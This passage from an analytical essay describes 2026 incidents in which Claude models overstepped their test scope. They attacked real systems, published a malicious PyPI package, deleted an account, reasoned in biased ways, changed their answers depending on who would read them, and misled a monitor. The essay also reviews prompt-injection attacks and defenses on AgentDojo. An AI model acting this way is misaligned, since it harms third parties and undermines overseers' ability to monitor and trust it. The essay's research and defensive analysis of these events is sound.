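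AttriGuard, from March 2026, changes the outside text instead of deleting it. At each step, the software keeps the agent's past actions unchanged, rewrites the tool results, and has the agent choose its next action again. The rewriting is meant to preserve facts while weakening anything that pushes the agent to act. It turns structured data into prose and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text contains that instruction. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary for the task.

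The original tool call goes ahead if the rerun produces an identical one. If the rerun calls the same tool with different details, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the user's task. If the rerun does not call that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

He et al. ran 882 AgentDojo attacks in each of four standard styles. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, none succeeded against either model. Gemini completed 67% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard, up from 58%, while Llama completed 54%, down from 60%. Each task took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

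Fixed attacks are a weak test, so He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that had full knowledge of the defense and 200 tries at each of 61 tasks. The attacker succeeded on 6.6% of the tasks with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defenses they tested this way. Raising the limit to 500 tries did not help the attacker against AttriGuard on Gemini.

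All the successful attacks were meant to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, so visiting it looked like a reasonable part of the user's task. The text no longer needed to contain a command, and the call remained after the rewriting.

### Influence and authority

A tool result can be essential to an action the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up in a banking tool, so the transfer depends on the tool's output, even though the user chose Alice as the recipient. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) argues that defenses based on influence can mistake this normal dependence for an attack.

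They built 24 matched cases to test the argument. In each case, the user authorizes the same action with the same details, and the two versions differ only in whether one necessary detail comes from the user's request or from a legitimate tool. They then compared the tool version with an unauthorized action of the same type, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. Two models calculated a score like CausalArmor's, where a lower score means the action looks more like an attack.

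| Change | Average shift, Llama scores | Average shift, Gemma scores |
|---|---|---|
| The tool supplies the detail instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action is unauthorized instead of authorized | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The harmless change lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models. On average, it lowered the score more than the change in authorization did, with a larger drop in 23 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma. The score does contain information about attacks, since unauthorized actions scored lower on average, but no threshold cleanly separated them from authorized ones. A threshold that flagged no authorized actions missed 75% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

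Removal produces this result because the transfer needs both the request and the account number, so deleting either one makes that exact transfer very unlikely. Both therefore get a large score, as in the invented case where both inputs are necessary, and comparing the two scores reveals little about who chose the recipient.

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard, which should do better because its rewriting is meant to leave the account number in place. It blocked 47.1% of 240 authorized calls and 36.3% of 240 unauthorized ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 36 points in one direction to 15 in the other, so it is unclear which group AttriGuard blocks more. The judge model blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorized ones, but 138 unauthorized calls skipped the review because they matched the rerun exactly, compared with 70 authorized calls.

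The same paper also has evidence in AttriGuard's favor. Ahad and colleagues ran agents from start to finish on 14 tasks, with and without the defense. When a tool result contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The user's intended outcome occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that users would lose more of their intended outcomes with the defense when instructions conflicted, but the result went the other way.

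An agent can continue its run after a call is blocked, which helps explain the gap between these results. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, but in none of the nine runs where it blocked an authorized one.

He and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. They distinguish between the evidence outside text provides and the control it exerts, and they count only excess control as a sign of attack. They also concede that attribution works less well as users delegate more. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker only has to add an item, and no test of influence can establish whether the item is genuine. They did not test such cases.

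CausalArmor protects against false alarms differently. It cleans a suspicious passage and lets the agent try again, so a wrongly flagged account number can remain after the cleaning. False alarms may still keep the agent from finishing some tasks, since the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed fell by about six or seven percentage points for two of the three models Kim and colleagues tested.

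The criticism is therefore stronger against using an influence score to decide authorization than against using the defenses at all. Its main evidence comes from 24 constructed cases and a reconstruction of CausalArmor, whose code Ahad and colleagues could not obtain. They recommend checking authority separately, for instance by confirming that the recipient is the person the user named. An evaluator investigating a harmful tool call also needs to check influence and authority separately. Deleting or rewriting the web page shows whether it influenced the call, but whether it was allowed to depends on the user's instructions and the system's rules.

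### Sentences and internal states

Removal and addition can also work on single sentences. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reveal an agent's history one step at a time to find steps that sharply raise the probability of its final action. They then score each sentence in those steps by adding two numbers: the fall in the action's log-probability when they delete the sentence, and the action's log-probability given the sentence alone minus its log-probability given the full text.

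In one test, an agent read an email containing an injected command and sent private address data to a stranger. The method gave the injected command the highest score. Across eight constructed runs, 94% of the time its top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked, compared with 81% for removal alone. This test is small and measures agreement with people's judgments rather than the effect of rerunning the agent.

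Adding the two numbers also loses information. The full-text term cancels, so the score only compares the sentence alone with the rest of the text. If the text consists of two equally important sentences, the score is zero whether either one is enough on its own or both are necessary. Reporting the two numbers separately would distinguish these cases.

None of these methods can show whether the model treated a passage as an instruction or as information. In *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a command was an instruction to follow or data to process. It scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when the formatting cues it had seen in training were misleading.

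A readable signal doesn't necessarily affect behavior, so they also edited it. In pairs of prompts that called for different tools, they replaced the part of one prompt's internal state along the instruction-or-data direction with the same part from the other prompt. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this never changed the chosen tool at the layers they tested up to layer 16, but it did in 82% to 98% of pairs at layers 18 to 22.

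For AgentDojo attacks, they estimated a separate direction by comparing runs in which the agent obeyed an injection with runs in which it resisted. Editing the Qwen model's state along that direction at the injected text cut attack success from 84% to 28%. The same edit at a random position left attack success at 83%, so the effect depended on where they made the edit.

These edits require access to the model's internals, and they generalize poorly. A direction learned from one kind of source, such as tool outputs, did little against injections in another, such as stored memory. On a Llama model, a fixed edit also failed to reduce attacks that adapted to it. Yu and colleagues caution that a model's sensitivity to an edit does not establish how the unedited model uses that direction.

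## The 2026 Claude cybersecurity incidents: misleading situation or model disposition

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly given several Claude models false information in test prompts, and that the models had broken into real organizations' computer systems. Unlike in the earlier cases, the misleading text did not come from an attacker, but the attribution question is still whether the false information caused the break-ins or the models were prone to such behavior anyway.

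Anthropic describes the incidents in two 2026 reports, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September). The incidents happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access but did not specify which systems were in scope. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left it connected to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released versions.

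Four models attacked real systems, in seven runs:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. It looked for the target elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognizing that the company was real.
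- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. In one of them it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. It then broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident last and has not studied it as closely, so the experiments below concern the other three.

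### The July and September explanations

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It reasoned that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because the prompt ruled out internet access. Capture-the-flag exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the simulation. Anthropic also noted that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

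Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) identified two problems in the models' behavior in addition to the operational failure. The September report examined both in depth. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote.

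Both explanations come from Anthropic, which trained the models. METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but had apparently published no findings by early December 2026. Its two autumn publications on Anthropic don't cover the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

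### Changing the evidence shown to Mythos 5

Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided it was probably on a simulated internet. If this mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack.

Anthropic tested this by restarting the run at two points. At action 58 the model was still exploring its surroundings, and at action 67 it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added evidence that the internet was real, added evidence that it was simulated, or left the transcript unchanged, then let the model continue for five turns. They got these results at action 67:

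| Evidence added | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Suggests a real system | 88% | About 45% |
| Suggests a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

At action 58, the rate of out-of-scope action was higher, at 74% to 89%, but the evidence again made no significant difference.

These results suggest that the model's stated belief had little influence on what it did. However, the added evidence may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed, since a model can write that a target may be real while still treating it as a simulation. When the researchers asked in a follow-up whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 10% of unedited replays and 17% of those with evidence of a real system. These figures combine both restart points, and their error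 bars overlap.

In another condition, the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. The model never published the package by the original route in these replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Telling the model the truth plainly therefore stopped the original plan, while giving it strong hints made almost no difference, so whether its uncertainty caused the attack depends on which of the two is used as the comparison. A model that stops only when it is certain of doing harm is reckless in the ordinary sense of the word, so this pattern supports the September explanation even if the model did mostly believe it was in a simulation.

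Anthropic also tested whether the model continued mainly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a user message near the points where it took harmful actions, reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when there was one turn between the reminder and the action, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

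Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, but the decline may exaggerate how quickly a reminder wears off. If the intervening turns came from the original recording, as the design suggests, the model wrote them without seeing the reminder. The edited transcript would then show a model that had already ignored the instruction for three turns, whereas a model that had received the message would usually have stopped at once. The 40% is closer to the direct effect of an old reminder than to the total effect of giving one. The published conditions also lack a neutral user message as a placebo, so some of the 90% might come from the interruption itself.

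### Was the reasoning biased?

To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies judged that 79% of the results were likely signs of a real system. During the original run, the model clearly reached that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether the system was real the rest of the time.

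The gap is large, but bias may not be its only cause. The separate copies had not seen the original prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its instructions has some reason to read ambiguous evidence differently. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the original model commented only when the question came up in its reasoning. Showing the copies the original prompt along with each result would help separate the effect of the false statement from the effect of the model's earlier actions.

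The model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to explain by trust in the prompt alone, because they changed with the audience and with pressure to justify itself while the evidence stayed the same. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

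Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words gave a weaker hint of the same kind. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, one tool's description indicated that the environment was real. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

### What stopped the other two models

The July report cited the internal research model's decision to stop as one reason for optimism. But when Anthropic restarted the run from the point where the model recognized the real company, and let it take up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

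The model might still have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are strongly correlated, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely.

Evidence about whether the company was real did affect whether this model stopped. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name and other identifying details with fictitious ones. When they wrote the start of its reasoning, it stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening and every time after a statement that the company was real.

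The lack of an option to end the task also contributed. In another experiment, the researchers edited the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. When restarted at the point where it found its target missing, the model gave up within four turns in every replay. When restarted later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. The missing option is a situational cause, separate from the false statement about internet access. Including it in the test would probably have prevented this attack even with the connection open.

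Opus 4.7 usually recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so it needed a different kind of information. Anthropic restarted the run with added evidence about either the company or the model's authorization.

| Evidence added | Only reads pages or data | Alters data, scans or tries to bypass access controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
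| Record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, because the model already accepted that it was. With the banner condition as the baseline, the excess fraction for the more serious actions is about 0.90, so at least 90% of them would not have happened if the model had seen the banner. That estimate is rough, because the percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would make the 2.1% a single replay.

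"The model thought it was in a simulation" is a poor explanation for the incidents as a group. It fits much of what Mythos 5 and the internal model wrote, but Opus 4.7's mistake was about whether it had permission.

### Giving other models the same situation

The replays above change only the model's situation. To measure how much a model's disposition contributes, the researchers also have to change the model while keeping the situation the same.

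Anthropic did this first by having other Claude models continue the recorded transcripts for one turn. At action 67 of the Mythos 5 run, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of replays. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 declined in 100% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%. But at the point where the internal research model began to attack its target's neighbors, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time. Opus 5 was thus the safest model in one situation and among the worst in another, so its behavior would be hard to describe as a single tendency to misbehave.

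Because a single turn is a short test and starts from another model's misconduct, Anthropic also built simulated exercises that ran from the beginning. The only solution to each exercise lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The five other models tested ranged from 12% to 39%.

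Mythos 5 stands out so clearly that its disposition must have mattered in these simulations. The newer models had lower rates because they were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to take severe actions when they did.

It is less certain how often any of these models would do the same on the real internet. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to elicit misconduct, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model also thought the situation was fake in some way, and in these tests it was right. A model might behave more carefully if it had better reasons to think its environment was real.

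Anthropic came closest to changing the disposition itself when it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on more exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries. One type of exercise made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. In simulated tests, the retrained version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of the model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. The comparison suggests that training contributed to the behavior, although Anthropic found no single root cause.

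### How far to trust the replays

Anthropic acknowledges that its edited transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original environments. In the longer replays, another Claude model wrote the tools' responses, so those replays were much looser reconstructions than the restored states that a replay certificate checks. An odd response could have made a real system look simulated or a simulated one look real.

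The replays also began partway through the runs, when the context already contained the model's earlier plans and actions, so some misconduct in the replays may be a continuation of the earlier behavior. A replay from action 67 cannot show whether Mythos 5 would have reached that point under a more accurate prompt.

Language models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all of them by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in individual rates. At action 67, for instance, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in about 45% of five-turn replays and proceeded with its plan in about 77% of single-turn replays. The two tests used different measures, so neither figure is the definitive probability of an attack from that point.

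A grader's errors may also depend on what the attacking model writes. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. The reasoning had misled the monitor by repeatedly describing everything as simulated. The graders in the resampling experiments had narrower tasks, but a grader that reads such reasoning could make similar mistakes.

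### Why both causes remain

The open internet connection was almost certainly necessary for the real harm. With the network sealed, Mythos 5 might have written the same package and tried to publish it, but no outside system could have installed it. Anthropic also believes that isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents. Models can escape a sealed network, as OpenAI disclosed in July that its own had, but Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by Claude to escape.

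The false statement in the prompt is a separate possible cause. If Anthropic had left the connection open but disclosed it in the prompt, the models could still have reached real companies, but would have had less reason to think those companies were simulated. In July, Anthropic said that such a prompt might have changed the models' behavior. Testing this would require running the exercises from the start with a true statement, a false one and none. The published experiments add corrections later in the run, so they do not measure how much the original statement contributed.

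Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies even if the model turns out to have access. But instructions might not have been enough for Mythos 5, which took severely harmful actions in 82% of the simulated exercises even though they stated a scope.

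A case without the misconfiguration also points to the model's disposition. AISI, the UK government institute, tested Mythos 5 on a different capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Because the tests differed, this rate cannot serve as a baseline for Anthropic's incidents, but the behavior did not depend on accidental internet access.

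AISI's researchers then ran their own simulated versions of that test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. These findings independently support the September explanation and make it less convincing that an honest mistake about the environment fully explains the model's behaviour.

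Some commentators still emphasize the test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain "rather than four independent model failures". The shared contractor explains why four different models all reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 was so much more willing than other models to misuse that access in the simulations.

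For the PyPI attack, the evidence suggests that the harm required both the open connection and a model willing to go ahead. Sealing the network would have kept the package away from outside systems, and a model like Opus 5 would probably have declined to publish it. Either change could have prevented the harm, so showing that one condition was necessary does not make the other irrelevant. The evidence that disposition was necessary is weaker for the internal research model's attack, because Opus 5 almost always went ahead there too. In that case, a working way to exit the impossible task might have helped more than switching to Opus 5.

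## The prompt's share and the model's share

The PyPI attack needed both an open internet connection and a model that would misuse it. When an outcome needs two causes, people often want to know how much each contributed, and may settle on a split like "60% prompt, 40% model". In the main example, violations occur in 40 of 100 attack runs and 10 of 100 plain runs, which may seem to justify crediting the prompt with 30 of the 40 violations and the model with the other 10, a split of 75% to 25%.

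The 75% is the excess fraction, the smallest share of these violations that could have needed the attack. All 40 violations needed the model, since they would disappear if the evaluator swapped in a model that always refuses. The model's share is therefore 100%, not the remaining 25%. The attack's share and the model's share add up to at least 175% because most of the violations needed both.

### Bricks and mortar

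*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article on human genetics, explains when we can divide a single event among its causes. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of an individual event each one caused.

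Parts of a harmful response can sometimes be counted. If an answer lists ten steps and the user's prompt already contained three of them, the model supplied seven. This count measures where the content came from, but not what made the model write it. The prompt and the model cause that jointly, since the attack does nothing until a model processes it.

Scientists can't say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes, so they often ask instead how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one, whose answer depends on which population they study.

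The philosopher Elliott Sober refined the argument in 1988 by separating the question of how much each cause contributed to an effect from the question of which cause made more difference to it. The second question can have an answer even when the first does not, provided we specify what we are comparing each cause with. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves special credit in a single case, and argues that the usual statistical method measures their importance poorly even for populations.

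### One attack on two models

Suppose an evaluator tries the same attack on a weak model and a robust one and gets these invented results.

| Model | Plain request | Attack | Percentage points added | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 90% | 60 | 3 |
| Robust | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |

The attack had a larger effect on the weak model when measured by the difference in violation rates, but a larger effect on the robust model when measured by their ratio. Measured by odds, the effect is again larger on the weak model, where the attack multiplies the odds of a violation by 21, compared with about 5 for the robust model.

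The points added give the number of extra violations an attacker can expect per 100 tries, while the ratio matters more for explaining a violation that has already happened. By the bounds given earlier, the probability of necessity is between 0.67 and 0.78 for the weak model and between 0.80 and 1 for the robust one, so a violation by the robust model is more likely to have needed the attack. The probability of sufficiency is higher for the weak model, at least 0.86 compared with at most about 0.05 for the robust one.

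Dividing the effect between prompt and model is no easier, because the result depends on which one we change first. The rate rises by 89 points from the robust model with a plain request (1%) to the weak model under attack (90%). If we add the attack first, it contributes 4 points and the change of model contributes 85, so the attack's share is about 4%. If we change the model first, the change contributes 29 points and the attack contributes 60, so the attack's share is 67%. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives the attack 36%, although 56 of the 89 points require both the attack and the weak model.

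Analyzing the variation across a whole deployment requires another arbitrary choice, the mix of traffic. The next table divides the variance in violation rates among the attack, the model and their interaction when half of the requests to each model use the attack.

| Traffic on the weak model | Attack | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| 95% | 81% | 15% | 4% |

The attack's share quadruples although neither the models nor the attack changed. With 95% of traffic on one model, differences between models can explain little of the variation in output. Lewontin calls the analysis of variance "local" for this reason.

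He also warns that removing one source of variation can increase the total. That happens here if traffic is split evenly between the models and every user adopts the attack. The prompts no longer vary, but the variance rises from 0.126 to 0.181 because the models differ far more under attack than on plain requests.

A share of the variance is also a poor guide to what would reduce violations. Lewontin's main point was that a highly heritable trait need not be hard to change. Even a trait that is completely heritable in one population can respond to a simple change in the environment. Similarly, if every user sends the same prompt, all the variation in violations comes from the models, yet rewriting that prompt might prevent most of the violations.

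Lewontin allows an exception when the effects are additive. If an attack adds the same number of percentage points to every model's violation rate, its effect does not depend on the mix of models. Violation rates are rarely additive, because no rate can exceed 100%. An attack that adds 60 points to a model at 30% cannot add 60 to a model at 50%.

### Picking out one cause

People still name one cause when they know there were several. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no good scientific reason to call only one of them the cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré replied in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that the choice is not arbitrary, because people tend to pick deliberate human acts and conditions that are abnormal in the circumstances. Oxygen is a background condition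 of most fires, but we would call it the cause of a fire in a laboratory that was supposed to exclude it.

This explains how two people can agree on every number in the first table and disagree about the cause. Each blames the factor that was unusual in their own experience. A user who has watched the robust model refuse all day will blame the prompt that worked. An engineer who has sent that prompt to a dozen models, most of which refused, will blame the model that complied. Somebody wrote the jailbreak on purpose, which is another reason to call it "the" cause, but that intent is not a measure of how much it raised the violation rate.

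### What the attack reveals

Some would say an attack only reveals a disposition the model already had, as a blow reveals that a glass was fragile. The description suits language models because a prompt does not normally change a trained model's parameters. A model that violates its policy in 40% of runs under an attack was already disposed to respond that way before anyone wrote the attack.

But the same is true of every successful attack, so we can't use this observation to distinguish a badly trained model from a good one. The attack is still a cause of the output, just as a blow is a cause of a fragile glass breaking.

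Models differ in the conditions under which they fail. A tendency to violate the policy when answering ordinary questions will show up every day in a popular product, but one that takes thousands of attempts to find may never appear unless somebody looks for it. It is therefore more useful to say that a model "violates the policy in 10% of plain runs and 40% of runs under this attack" than that it "was always capable of this."

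### Inducement and predisposition

US criminal law makes a similar distinction for people. A defendant can plead entrapment if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already predisposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents posing as a pen pal and various organizations wrote to a Nebraska farmer, Keith Jacobson, for more than two years before he ordered illegal pornography by mail. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government approached him.

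In a red-team test, the plain request resembles an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime, and the attack resembles the inducement, so the violation rate for plain requests is the evidence of predisposition. *Jacobson* is a reason for caution about using the violation rate under attack this way, since what a subject does after two years of persuasion is weak evidence of what it would have done without any.

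A model differs from a defendant like Jacobson in several ways. Nobody could return Jacobson to the day before the first letter and simply offer him the magazine. Courts have to infer predisposition from a person's history, and the persuasion may itself have changed the person. An evaluator can send a model the plain request in a thousand fresh conversations. An earlier attack doesn't affect them unless the system keeps a memory between sessions or the developer trains the model on its conversations. A criminal court also needs a yes-or-no verdict on one defendant, but the model in the main example is predisposed 10% of the time.

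The most important difference from red teaming is that the entrapment defense exists to protect people from a government that manufactures crimes in order to punish them. A red team does not punish the model, and real attackers will use whatever inducement works, so the objection that the tester provoked the output does not show that the model is secure. The objection is fair only when the tester presents the result as the model's ordinary behavior.

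### Simple prompts in the Munich court

Companies have raised that objection in copyright suits over copied output. GEMA, a German music rights organization, sued OpenAI because GPT-4 and GPT-4o had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because the model generates them in response to prompts, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

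The official text of the ruling, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes both sides' prompts. GEMA's lawyers had asked for the lyrics by song title, then for the chorus or a verse. To show that users can provoke such outputs, OpenAI gave the court a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and writing the result of six times six. Together, the answers formed two lines from the chorus of each of two songs.

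The court agreed that users can provoke outputs but found GEMA's questions very different from the riddle. It also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

We can test the court's distinction by imagining a model that was never trained on the songs. It could still solve the riddle, because the clues determine the words, but it could not produce the lyrics from a title alone. The words therefore came from the prompt in OpenAI's example and from the model in GEMA's.

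GEMA's lawyers ran some of their queries through custom versions of the chatbot, with instructions describing an expert who could reproduce song lyrics correctly and completely. An evaluator would want to repeat those queries without the instructions to see whether they mattered. The instructions probably do not explain the whole result, since the lawyers also used the ordinary chatbot.

The court based liability for the copies made in the outputs on who controlled the copying. It held that OpenAI did, because the company had selected the training data and was responsible for how the models were built. Control might pass to a user who provokes an output, but typing a simple prompt is not enough. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, says the ruling was still under appeal on July 31, 2026.

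On that day, the same court ruled against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. Munich Regional Court I (2026) describes how GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style such as "Latino Pop", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They submitted the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song, and the software returned two recordings each time. GEMA then picked the output that showed the infringement most clearly. For the song with 176 submissions, it could have chosen from 352 recordings.

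According to *GEMA v Suno AI*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, Suno called the prompts "complex" and "deliberately aimed at infringing copyright". The court found them simple and open-ended, and held that repeating them did not shift responsibility to GEMA because the wording never changed.

Picking the clearest of 352 recordings would badly distort an estimate of how often Suno copies a song, but it is much less of a problem for working out where the melody came from. Repeating a prompt 176 times doesn't add a melody to it, and a few hundred tries are unlikely to reproduce a well-known tune by chance. The lyrics constrain the rhythm somewhat, though GEMA argued that they affect only which syllables are stressed. The Suno ruling was not yet final when the court announced it.

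Munich Regional Court I contrasts these outputs with *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 US case about books used to train a language model. In that case, even adversarial prompting got the model to reproduce no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. A failed attack can be easier to interpret than a successful one. If prompts designed to extract the text recovered so little, ordinary questions would probably recover no more, provided the adversarial prompts were well designed.

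### Grok's instructions

The disputed input can also come from the company that runs the model. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and made antisemitic comments on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a July 7 update, which stayed live for 16 hours, had accidentally added outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed these instructions rather than the underlying language model, and that they led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

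Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concludes that Grok's training and the material it aggregates probably contributed as well. This is compatible with xAI's account. If the model was the same before and after the update, the update can explain why the posts appeared that day and not the day before, but the model may still have contributed. Testing this would require giving the same instructions and posts to other models, as Anthropic did with the transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents. If the other models answered without praising Hitler, then the posts also depended on something about Grok.

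The timing leaves some doubt even about the instructions' role. Czopek reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Because the two changes were only days apart, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Running Grok with each change alone, with both and with neither would separate them. xAI said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system. Those steps protect users but do not show how much each instruction contributed.

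### Foreseeable attacks

Suppose a security guard leaves a warehouse unlocked and a thief empties it. The thief's deliberate act caused the loss, but the guard is still responsible for it, because the guard's job was to keep thieves out. Hart and Honoré held that we usually don't trace responsibility back past a later deliberate act, but they recognized cases like this one, where someone has a duty to deny others the opportunity for such an act. A developer that promises safeguards against jailbreaks is in much the same position.

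Foreseeability can change a judgment of responsibility without changing any causal finding. Suppose two developers' models both violate their policies in 10% of plain runs and 40% of attack runs. The first model was attacked with a jailbreak that had been public for a year, and the second with a technique nobody had seen before. The probability of necessity is between 0.75 and 1 in both cases, but the first developer is more clearly at fault because it could have tested for the attack. The size of the difference in fault depends on what a fix would have cost and what the first developer had told its customers.

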